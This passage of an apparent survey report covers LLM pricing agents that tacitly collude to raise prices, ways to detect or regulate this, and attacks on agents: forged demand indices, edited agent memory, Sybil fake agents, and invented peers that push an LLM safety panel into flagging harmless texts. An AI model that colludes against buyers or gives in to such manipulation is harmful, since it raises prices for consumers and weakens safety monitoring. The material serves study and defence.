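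Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, and the wording of the instructions strongly affected how far they rose. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and it brought profits close to those of a monopoly. Prices were still too high with the other version, which mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. A firm could write either instruction without intending to collude.

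Fish and colleagues then tested why this happened. They returned to an earlier point in the experiment and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a warning against price wars, taken from another run. The agent then charged substantially more. This is better evidence than the reasoning alone, since a model's explanation may not be what caused its choice. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price by keeping their own prices low for several periods, much as the theory requires.

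The paper has gone through several versions since January 2024. The latest version, from August 2026, reports similar results with GPT-5.2, with random changes in demand, and with sellers that run different algorithms.

The information an agent sees can affect prices as much as its instructions do. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model in the market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. Prices stayed high when agents set a price every period after reading both sellers' full price history. Prices soon fell nearly to the competitive level when agents read only a summary of their own results and revised their strategy every 25 periods.

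Further tests, in a market where the more expensive seller keeps some customers, showed that the information the agents received mattered most. The largest changes came from hiding the rival's prices and from summarising the history, whereas prices stayed high when the agents gave probabilities for several prices instead of naming one. An agent can hardly threaten or follow a rival if it can't see the rival's prices. Agents that saw the full history wrote about their rival in at least 96% of their notes, compared with at most 6% for those that saw only summaries of their own results.

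Huang and colleagues' experiment on tacit collusion is much weaker evidence. For ten rounds, three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 to make, and the cheapest seller won each sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. That happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also favoured long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient personality. A difference of three runs in five could easily be due to chance. The agents could also message one another, so the collusion wasn't tacit in the strict sense.

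### Does it help if the sellers are alike?

Sellers that think alike might find a common price more easily, and the simplest way to test this is to make them differ. Keppo and colleagues did so with pairs of agents running a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, then repeated some tests with GPT-5 mini. They set each agent's patience by writing a value of δ into its instructions, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. The table shows how far prices were above or below the competitive level.

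| Pair of agents | DeepSeek-based model | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |

The paper's results support a narrower claim than its conclusion that collusion is fragile when agents differ. For the DeepSeek-based model, the mixed pair's 10% is about halfway between the matched pairs' 0% and 22%, as we would expect if each short-sighted agent lowered the price by a similar amount and the difference between the agents had no extra effect. For GPT-5 mini, the mixed pair is well above the halfway point. The test with unequal data has no comparison pair in which neither agent sees the other's prices, so the lower price may come from the missing data rather than the inequality.

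GPT-5 mini's prices also remained very high in both unequal pairs, averaging about $2.00 and $2.09, above the monopoly price of $1.92. Collusion that keeps prices this high in unequal pairs isn't very fragile, though each test had only five runs.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm had a stronger effect. Prices ended only 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it if it was still learning. The Q-learner jumped between prices and didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices steady. The comparison exaggerates the effect, however, because Keppo and colleagues used the lower of the two final prices for these pairs and the average price for the others.

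A difference in model size hardly affected the price. A model with 32 billion parameters and a related one with 14 billion settled on prices 21% above the competitive level, although they took more than twice as long to do so as two models of equal size. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow.

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, four agents kept prices about as far above the competitive level as two did, though they took longer to settle. Keppo and colleagues report that extra sellers break up collusion, with prices 36% too high for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five, but they measured all of these against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With four sellers in the same market, the competitive price is only about $1.33, so the average price of $1.63 was 23% too high.

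### Four models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is the most direct test of the effect of sellers using the same model. Each market had four sellers, drawn from four cheap models with little or no reasoning: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Some markets had four copies of one model, others had two copies each of two models, and one type had one copy of each model. Each type of market was run 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

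In the table below, 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is the profit a single owner of all four sellers would earn. The competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

| Sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
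| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

Sellers in mixed markets earned an average of 31% of the extra profit, including three markets with GPT that the table omits. Sellers in single-model markets earned 40%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.38). Lee concludes that mixing models does not reduce collusion by itself, and that the choice of models matters more. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and tended to pull the others' prices up. DeepSeek sellers charged an average of $1.51 in DeepSeek-only markets and $1.79 when two of their rivals were Gemini.

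Buyers might see the results differently, because they care about prices. By Lee's figures, the average price was about $2.08 across the four single-model markets and $1.72 across the seven mixed ones. This gap doesn't show in profits, because profits also fall when sellers charge too much and lose customers, as the four GPT agents did. Most of the gap comes from GPT. Without it, the averages are $1.90 for single models and $1.82 for pairs, so mixing the other three models made little difference.

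The market with one seller of each model had the lowest prices. Its profits were also lower than the single-model average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), although the evidence weakens after Lee corrects for testing seven kinds of mixture. Lee reports that the other study to compare same-company and cross-company pairs, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), found broadly similar collusion in both. That study had only two sellers, and they chose quantities rather than prices.

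Copies of a model have an advantage because they start at a common price without having to find one. Gemini sellers opened at exactly $3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers opened at exactly $2.50 in all 220 of theirs. A shared starting price can also hurt the sellers. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed stuck at $3.00, so far above the monopoly level that each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative arrangement.

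Prices in these markets stayed high largely because the agents stopped reacting to rivals' prices. The threat of a price war can't fully explain it. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers that were newly undercut by a rival lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Undercutting was therefore profitable. DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers in their market and captured 87% of the extra profit, compared with 59% for Gemini.

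A seller that learns to undercut a language model's high price could bring prices down for everyone. In one experiment by Bichler and colleagues, a learning algorithm was given what every possible price would have earned, and it kept its price one or two steps below a language model's. The algorithm earned 71% of the profits over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model lowered its price, and both sellers' prices fell close to the competitive range.

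Using the same model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tacit collusion. Rival sellers using different models could still collude if the software around those models shows each one the other's full price history, and sellers using the same model could compete hard if the software hides that history.

### Petrol stations and online shops

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), cited by Lee and by Keppo and colleagues, studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, a single adopter should also have gained something. The pattern fits the idea that the programs learned not to undercut each other.

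The stations didn't announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in how each station set prices. They also couldn't see which programs the stations used, so they couldn't determine whether two stations with the same program raised prices more than two with different programs.

Software can also raise prices without a price war. Brown and MacKay (2023) studied online sellers that change prices at different speeds. Suppose one shop changes its prices every hour and its rival once a week. If the slow shop cuts its price, the fast one can undercut it within the hour, so the slow shop has little to gain from cutting. Both shops' prices then stay higher, even if neither expects a punishment beyond ordinary competition.

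Some firms now use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention two airlines, Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Such firms may have become better at finding customers who will pay more, so larger markups alone don't show collusion. Keppo and colleagues say language-model pricing is too recent to have produced much public data.

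### A signal from outside

The petrol stations could behave in two ways, and the theory doesn't determine which one they choose, but an outside signal can. In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann described what is now called a correlation device, which gives players a signal before they act. Each player does best to follow the signal as long as the others do. At a traffic light, for example, a driver goes on green because the drivers on the other road have a red light.

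Suppose both stations currently charge the low price and δ is 0.9. Each has to decide whether to raise its price tomorrow. If both do, they earn 12 a day from then on, worth 120 in total. If neither does, they earn 8 a day, worth 80. If only one raises its price, it earns 4 for a day while the other earns 18, and then both go back to earning 8 a day. These earnings are worth 76 to the station that raised its price and 90 to the other.

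| | Rival raises | Rival stays low |
|---|---|---|
| This station raises | 120 | 76 |
| This station stays low | 90 | 80 |

Each station now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival raises its price or keeps it low. If q is the probability that the rival raises, raising is better when 120q + 76(1−q) is more than 90q + 80(1−q). This is true when q is above about 12%, so raising can be the better choice even when a station thinks its rival will probably stay low.

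A public index of petrol demand could supply that reason. If each station expects the other to raise its price whenever the index passes 100, each does best to raise its own. This works even if the index is unrelated to actual demand, as long as both stations watch it and each expects the other to act on it.

A signal can't create an equilibrium that sellers are too impatient to sustain. If δ were 0.5, raising together would be worth 24, while staying low as the rival raised would be worth 26, so neither station should follow the index. A signal also can't create such an equilibrium when sellers meet only once. Bichler and colleagues note that when their market is played for a single round, no correlation device can leave a seller with more than the smallest possible step above cost.

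### Could an attacker plant the signal?

Franklin and colleagues' tacit collusion trap relies on this mechanism, with a planted index as the signal. None of the pricing experiments described here tested the trap, since they gave the agents prices, sales and profits but no outside signal to forge.

The agents that read an inserted passage about price wars raised their prices, so an attacker who could edit an agent's notes might raise prices the same way. The attacker would need access to the agent's memory, which is much harder to get than a place on a public website.

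Agents can also follow another seller's price increases. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell. From the third period, the language model matched the program's price, and the two split the customers. That counted as a sale for the program, so it raised its price again. Both reached the highest allowed price by period 21. This was a single run, but it suggests that a seller with a very simple rule can lead a language model to raise its price substantially.

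Whoever leads prices in this way has to sell something in the market, or at least appear to. One party could pose as several sellers, which would make the pattern more convincing. Leading openly is also a poor way to make money, since sellers who charge slightly less than the leader earn more. A dishonest seller could avoid this loss by using a planted index to get its rivals to raise their prices, then charging slightly less than they do.

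An investor who owns shares in several of the sellers would also gain from higher prices without selling anything. A large buyer would want lower prices and might try to start a price war. The model by Keppo and colleagues assumes that sellers never see a price cut that didn't happen. If an attacker could fake a price cut, two stations with grim triggers would drop from 12 a day to 8 and never recover. The agents in Lee's market, which mostly ignored real price cuts, would be much harder to provoke.

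A false index might have the most influence when agents are new to a market or when something has just unsettled prices, because agents that have settled on a price may be less likely to change it. Gemini changed its price in half of the first 30 periods but in only 8% of the later ones, and Claude went from 27% to 3%.

Researchers could test all this fairly cheaply by running many copies of the same market and showing the sellers a random number labelled as a demand index. In some markets all the sellers would see the same number, and in others each would see its own. If prices rose more with the shared number than with the separate ones, the sellers would be using it to coordinate. As a control, researchers should also show the index to a seller with no rivals, because any business might raise its price if it believes demand is high.

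The researchers should then tell the agents that the index was meaningless and keep the market running. If prices stay high, exposing the forgery won't be enough to help the buyers.

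## Can collusion among agents be detected or designed out?

Price-fixing cases usually rest on an email, a recorded call or a confession. Tacit collusion leaves no such evidence, because the sellers never communicate. Investigators can still study prices and how each seller responds when a rival cuts its price. With a court order or the seller's consent, they can also read its source code and the instructions it gives its agent. If the agent is a language model, the code alone probably reveals little, since the same program can charge high or low prices depending on a sentence in its instructions.

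### Suspicious prices

A screen is a statistical test that searches market data for patterns that competition rarely produces. Some screens look for unusually steady prices. In 2006 the economist Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues reported that when a cartel that had rigged bids for frozen fish collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. Other screens look for margins that jump for no obvious reason, much as the study of German petrol stations did.

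Screens require little data beyond prices, so a regulator can run them on thousands of markets without anyone's permission. But they are reliable only if competing sellers don't produce the same patterns as colluding ones, which is doubtful when the sellers are copies of one model. In Lee's experiment, the Gemini sellers set identical opening prices before any of them had seen another's, so a screen for matching prices would have flagged them.

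False alarms can also outnumber correct ones because collusion is rare. Suppose sellers collude in 1% of 10,000 markets, and a screen catches 80% of those markets but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 markets with collusion and 495 without it, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct. Investigators can use a screen to decide which markets to examine, but they need other evidence to establish guilt.

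### Auditing one seller's data

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing a single seller's records for regret, the extra profit the seller could have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. When the two petrol stations described earlier both charge the high price, each earns 12 a day. Either could have earned 18 by charging the low price, so its regret is 6. When both charge the low price, each earns 8 and would have earned 4 by charging more, so neither has any regret. The colluding stations fail the audit because regret is calculated with the rival's price held fixed, which leaves out the price war they were trying to avoid.

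*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses a strict measure called calibrated regret. The auditor takes all the days on which the seller charged, say, $2.00, checks whether another price would have earned more on those days, and repeats this for every price the seller used. Comparing the seller's profit only with what one fixed price would have earned all year would be too lenient. The paper showed that an opponent can manipulate some algorithms that meet this weaker standard into charging too much.

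The auditor can't see what a seller would have earned at prices it never tried, so the 2024 audit required algorithms to give every price some chance of being used. The 2025 version drops this requirement and uses the highest regret compatible with the data. A seller that has hardly experimented may therefore fail the audit because there is too little evidence about it.

A seller can also fail the test because it is bad at setting prices, as the GPT-5 nano sellers in Lee's markets were. A shop that keeps its price up only because a faster rival would undercut any reduction would probably fail too. Hartline and colleagues think their approach suggests a per se rule, which condemns conduct without inquiring into its purpose or effects. Under such a rule, regulators would not need to find an agreement, but they would punish incompetent sellers along with colluding ones.

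### Cutting a rival's price on purpose

Before a company releases a pricing agent, testers can run it in a simulated market, force a rival to cut its price and see whether the agent punishes the cut. They must first work out how a competitive seller would respond.

In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the competitive price is $1.47. Suppose agents A and B have settled at $1.80, and testers hold A's price at $1.50 for a week. B's most profitable price that week is about $1.48, so cutting to $1.48 is ordinary competition. Cutting to $1.35 would earn B less and look like punishment. Once A is back at $1.80, B's most profitable price is about $1.61, so staying far below that would also look like punishment.

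Checking whether an agent follows its rival's price can be a misleading test for collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat the main experiment by Fish and colleagues. Agents given the instruction that led to high prices lowered their price by about 8 cents in the period after a rival cut its price by a dollar. Agents given the instruction that led to prices slightly below the competitive level lowered theirs by about 17 cents, so the test pointed more strongly to collusion among the agents that weren't overcharging. Near the competitive price, a seller that always chose the most profitable response to its rival's last price would lower its own by about 42 cents after the same cut, without trying to punish the rival.

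Agents that mostly ignore price cuts, like the Gemini and Claude sellers in Lee's markets, can also pass a punishment test while charging too much. Testers should also check the price level, which is easy in a simulation because they know the costs and the demand. They also need realistic rivals. DeepSeek, for example, charges more alongside a high-priced competitor, and a test against copies of the same agent could miss this behavior.

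Testers can also read the agents' plans. Garra found 1,610 sentences that mentioned price wars. Agents with the high-price instruction wrote 73.5% of the sentences about avoiding a price war, and agents with the other instruction wrote 69.7% of those about starting one. This could help a tester choose between instructions, but wanting to avoid a price war is also ordinary business sense. Unlike Fish and colleagues, Garra did not test whether changing the plans would change prices.

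### Making price cuts pay

A marketplace can discourage collusion without detecting it. In 2023 the economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules that steer shoppers towards sellers that cut their prices.

Suppose the petrol stations were online shops, and the platform listed the cheaper one first. Undercutting might then earn 22 on the first day instead of 18. By the formula for the grim trigger, the lowest δ that sustains the high price would rise from 0.6 to (22 − 12)/(22 − 8), or about 0.71. Shops that change their prices daily could still collude, because their δ is close to 1. But suppose the shop that cut first also kept its top position afterwards and earned 13 a day, even during a price war. Undercutting would then earn more every day than the 12 from colluding, so no amount of patience would sustain the high price.

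Johnson and his co-authors found that steering can work in theory even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations, Q-learning algorithms could sometimes get round simple rules by taking turns to win the customers. Lowering prices could require rules that took account of past behaviour and treated sellers differently. The platform also needs a reason to lower prices, which it may lack if it earns a percentage of each sale.

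Another option is to let sellers see rivals' prices only after a delay or as rough averages. If a station takes k days to notice that its rival has cut its price, the rival earns 18 on each of those days, and the condition for collusion becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.6. A week's delay raises the required δ to 0.93. But at an interest rate of 10% a year, even a five-year delay would not deter two perfectly patient stations from colluding.

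Collusion among real agents may be easier to disrupt than the theory suggests. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, hiding rivals' prices lowered prices substantially. But rivals' prices are hard to hide, because buyers need to compare them and a seller can usually see the same page as a buyer.

### Warnings, penalties and an extra seller

Garra also tested three measures against high prices. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from their profits, based on economist Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of cartels. The deduction was larger when a seller had overcharged more so far and when the market's current price was higher. The third added a seller that picked random prices around $1.47. The table shows the results with the high-price instruction.

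| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra random seller | $1.33 | $1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The extra seller had the largest effect. A third product would lower the price in any competitive market, and here it would have done so by about 9 cents, but the agents' average price fell by about 40 cents. Random prices may have made it hard for the agents to settle on a common price, as happened when Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner. Garra notes that prices below the competitive level are not necessarily a good target, and adding a real seller is a much bigger step than fining one.

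The damages lowered prices even though nobody told the agents about them, and the agents' plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed. Late in the runs, the damages took less than 5% of gross profit on average. But they are essentially a tax on high prices, which would also lower the price of a seller with no rivals, so the lower prices don't show that coordination broke down. The simulated regulator also knew the competitive price, which a real one would have to estimate.

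Garra regards all these results as exploratory. They come from one model, with seven runs per condition. The significance tests compare the two instructions under each measure, so they don't show whether a measure lowered prices compared with doing nothing.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also suggests that monitoring has limits. It tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in markets where both buyers and sellers post offers. Regulatory oversight could curb collusion among sellers, but urgency could keep their prices coordinated even under oversight.

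### What US law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A seller that independently watches its rivals and matches their prices has made no such agreement, even if buyers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

Courts disagree about when shared software amounts to an agreement. Guests of Las Vegas hotels sued over Cendyn's pricing software. According to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels*, the trial court dismissed the case because the complaint lacked facts suggesting that the hotels had agreed with each other. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal.

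On 29 July 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar case against Atlantic City casino hotels in an *Opinion of the Court* (2026) by Judge McKee. According to PYMNTS, the guests alleged that the hotels shared current, confidential prices and occupancy figures through Cendyn's software and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court did not decide whether the allegations are true.

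The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and limited price cuts. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would settle the case against the company. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms:

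- The software may not use rivals' confidential data when it recommends rents.
- Its makers may train it on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- Its models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

The government was still defending the RealPage settlement in court in May 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

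Landlords have settled too, including Greystar, a large property manager, which admitted nothing. The *Final Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina restricts Greystar's use of software that relies on rivals' confidential data. It also bars Greystar from agreeing with other landlords, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. Here "tacitly" applies to the choice of software and does not make tacit collusion on rents illegal. Another landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

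These settlements deal mainly with confidential data. Critics quoted by Common Dreams object that landlords can also fix prices using public data. The language models in the pricing experiments needed only past prices of the kind any shopper could see, and no confidential data about their rivals' plans or costs.

California's law covers public data as well. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. Two shops that give the same language model each other's advertised prices might well fit this definition. But using a common pricing algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or similar agreement, or if someone coerces another business into adopting its recommendations. Lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms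 that use rivals' confidential data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

The law, in force since January 2026, also makes it easier to sue. A complaint under California's antitrust act must show that an agreement is plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York has a law aimed at rent-pricing software, but a federal injunction blocks its enforcement. The state asked the court on 13 October 2026 to lift the injunction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026).

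### A broader test in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even if they make no deal. MLex reports that an EU official told a conference that enforcers therefore don't have to prove an agreement. Firms are still allowed to adapt independently to their rivals' behavior, so agents that reach high prices only by watching one another remain a difficult case.

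The Eturas case, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2016, involved travel agencies that shared a booking system. Its operator sent them a message about limiting discounts and then built the limit into the system. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* says the case confirmed that firms can collude through a shared system without an explicit agreement. An agency that knew of the message could protect itself by publicly distancing itself from the limit or reporting it. A company whose agent reads such messages and silently follows them could also be treated as colluding, perhaps even if the message was forged.

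European Commission guidelines from 2023 warn of "collusion by code" and hold firms responsible for prices set through algorithms, according to Freshfields' *EU steps up on algorithmic pricing cartels*. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that by March 2026 officials had confirmed several non-public investigations into algorithmic pricing.

### Would anyone notice a planted index?

Suppose an attacker publishes a false index of rental demand, and competing agents use it as a cue to raise rents. A price screen might flag the increase, and an audit might find that each landlord would have earned more by charging less. Neither would show that the index was false, so investigators could blame the landlords who had trusted it. A test before release would also miss this vulnerability unless the testers included such an index and varied it.

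The settlements over rental software probably wouldn't stop this attack, because they restrict confidential information about particular properties and the attack uses a public index of demand. Delaying the index wouldn't help much either, because agents can coordinate on old information as long as they all see it at the same time.

Investigators would need records of what each agent read to find the forgery, as they would for a congestion attack. They could then check the index against actual leases and rerun the agents without it, if the landlords had kept the original instructions and data. None of the US settlement terms described here requires landlords to record which public sources their software reads.

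## How do fake agents sway a group's decision?

An attacker can create fake sellers as well as mislead real ones with a false index. In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities that appear to be independent. The attack can work on any system that treats the number of identities as evidence. The computer scientist John Douceur described it in 2002, and the name comes from a book about a woman said to have multiple personalities.

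Fake agents can distort several kinds of group decision:

- In a vote, each fake agent adds a ballot.
- In a rating system, fakes praise a seller or attack its rivals. If 20 customers give a shop an average of 3 stars out of 5, five fake five-star ratings raise the average to 3.4, and 20 raise it to 4.
- In an average with no upper limit, one fake may be enough. If 20 agents forecast demand of 100 units on average, a single fake forecast of 2,200 doubles the average to 200.
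- In a discussion, fakes can make a wrong answer look like the consensus, so that real agents adopt it.

Creating another agent identity costs almost nothing, as *Deliberative Curation* (2026) notes in a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together. The gain can be large. *AgentValve* (2026), which concerns markets open to any agent, warns that clients could suffer unlimited losses if they pay a provider more as its reputation rises.

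Reid and colleagues see some evidence of fabricated identities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. This shows how easily one person can run many agents, but it doesn't show that anyone used them in an attack, because people may have run them openly.

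### Seven honest votes and four fake ones

Suppose seven honest agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them are right is:

C(7, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁷⁻ᵏ

Here C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of seven. The formula gives a 21.0% chance that all seven are right, 36.7% that exactly six are, 27.5% that exactly five are and 11.5% that exactly four are. A majority needs at least four, so adding these chances shows that the group is right 96.7% of the time, more often than any one member.

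If four fake agents that always vote for the wrong answer join the seven honest agents, a correct majority takes six of the 11 votes, so at least six of the honest agents must be right. The chance that all seven are right is 21.0%, and the chance that exactly six are right is 36.7%, so the group chooses correctly 57.7% of the time.

If the seven honest agents are perfect copies, they are either all right or all wrong, and the group is right 80% of the time. Four fakes don't change this, because whenever the copies are right, they outvote the fakes seven to four.

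| Fake agents | Seven independent agents | Seven perfect copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 80% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 80% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 80% |
| 6 | 21.0% | 80% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

Without an attack, a group of identical agents is almost 17 percentage points less accurate than a group of independent ones, but it is more accurate against four or six fakes. Independent agents rarely all agree, so a few fakes can tip the result by siding with the honest agents that happen to be wrong. Real agents usually fall between these extremes, with an effective number between one and seven.

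The copies lose this advantage if an attacker finds one signal that fools them all. Suppose a forged report always fools one model and has no effect on any other. Seven copies of that model will all vote wrong, and the attacker needs no fake agents. If only one of the seven agents runs that model and the other six are independent, the group is still right 90% of the time. Adding the four fakes cuts this to 26%, because all six unaffected agents must then be right.

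So an attacker does more damage with fake votes against a varied group and with a forged report against a group of copies.

### When more than a third fail at once

Engineers have long had rules for networks of computers that must agree even if some of them fail or lie. A standard rule says that a network of N members can tolerate f faulty ones only if

N ≥ 3f + 1

so fewer than a third may be faulty. The network can't wait for more than N − f replies, because the f faulty members might never answer. But the silent members might be honest ones with slow connections, in which case all f faulty members are among those that replied. That leaves N − 2f honest replies, which must outnumber the f faulty ones, so N must be greater than 3f.

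Seven members can therefore tolerate two faulty ones. If each member fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, three or more fail together only about 0.4% of the time. If the seven are copies that fail on the same inputs, they all fail together 5% of the time. Adding members reduces this risk only when failures are independent. In a group of a hundred, independent members would almost never produce the 34 failures needed to break the rule, but copies would still all fail together 5% of the time.

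The mathematics still holds in that case, but its assumption that fewer than a third of the agents fail is false. Fake agents can also break this assumption by adding faulty members. Seven honest agents and four fakes make a group of 11, which can tolerate only three faults.

The rule guarantees only that the honest members can agree on one answer. If a false report has misled them all, they will agree on a wrong one.

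### Do language models follow the crowd?

The voting examples assume that the fakes can't change an honest agent's mind. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often give an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the room gives it. Many language models do something similar.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Each model first answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading what other models had supposedly said. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one attributed to its peers.

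| What the peers said | Broad exam | Hard science exam | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. But even when a model had kept its answer after one peer disagreed, four wrong peers overturned that answer about 15% of the time on the broad exam and 34% on the science exam. Models gave in most often when they could not check the answer themselves. Peers that claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers that simply stated an answer.

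Models vary widely around this average. On the broad exam, four wrong peers changed 2% of one model's correct answers and 84% of another's. More accurate models tended to keep their answers more often, but larger models did not. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that 8% of agents gave in when running one model, compared with 90% for another. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that in simulated social networks, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could change its opinion when only a minority did. An attacker would therefore need far fewer fakes against some models than against others.

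How often a model follows its peers also depends on how they are labelled. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models by showing them answers from seven peers, all of them wrong. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label. This rose to 16.7% when the peers seemed to belong to the model's own group, and fell to 7.6% when they seemed to belong to another. Even with meaningless labels, models assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. An attacker could exploit this because a fake agent can usually choose its own label.

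These experiments had conflicting results on whether one honest member reduces conformity. In Asch's experiments, a single ally made people far less likely to conform. Hussain and Nielbo also found that a correct peer reduced conformity. But Soffer and colleagues found that an ally from the same group as the majority made little difference. In their study, an ally from the other group made models follow their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time. The two teams used different models, questions and prompts, so it isn't clear which result would apply to a given system.

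In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, asking models to reason step by step halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Hussain and Nielbo tested simply instructing models to resist their peers. The strongest published method of this kind saved about 8 percentage points of correct answers on the broad exam, but it also made models 15 points less likely to accept a correction when their peers were right.

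### Votes and persuasion together

Conformity makes the four fakes much more dangerous. Suppose the seven honest agents see the fakes' answers before they vote, and each abandons a correct answer 22.8% of the time. That is the unrounded figure for four wrong peers on the broad exam. Each honest agent's accuracy then falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.772 = 62%.

| What the four fakes do | Seven independent agents | Seven perfect copies |
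|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 80% |
| Vote without persuading anyone | 58% | 80% |
| Persuade, but their votes don't count | 74% | 62% |
| Vote and persuade | 18% | 62% |

If someone removes the fakes' votes before the count, the independent group is still right only 74% of the time, because some honest agents have already switched their answers. The copies also lose accuracy, because they either all keep their answer or all switch. In practice the loss might be smaller, because the agents would probably also see one another's honest answers.

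The hiring experiment described earlier also suggests that removing the source of a bad influence can come too late, since the panel stayed biased after researchers withdrew one member's biased instructions.

### One message that sways a varied panel

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested whether using different models prevents this kind of failure. They asked six open models from five families whether texts were safe, and flagged a text when at least four of the six called it unsafe. Each model judged the text alone, then again after reading a message in which six invented peers gave the wrong answer. In a comparison condition, the peers said they had no comment.

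| Condition | Average model's false alarms | Panel's false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36% | 22% |
| Silent peers | 57% | 43% |
| Peers wrongly say "unsafe" | 88% | 100% |

When the invented peers called harmless texts unsafe, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish, the panel flagged the texts in all 1,483 cases.

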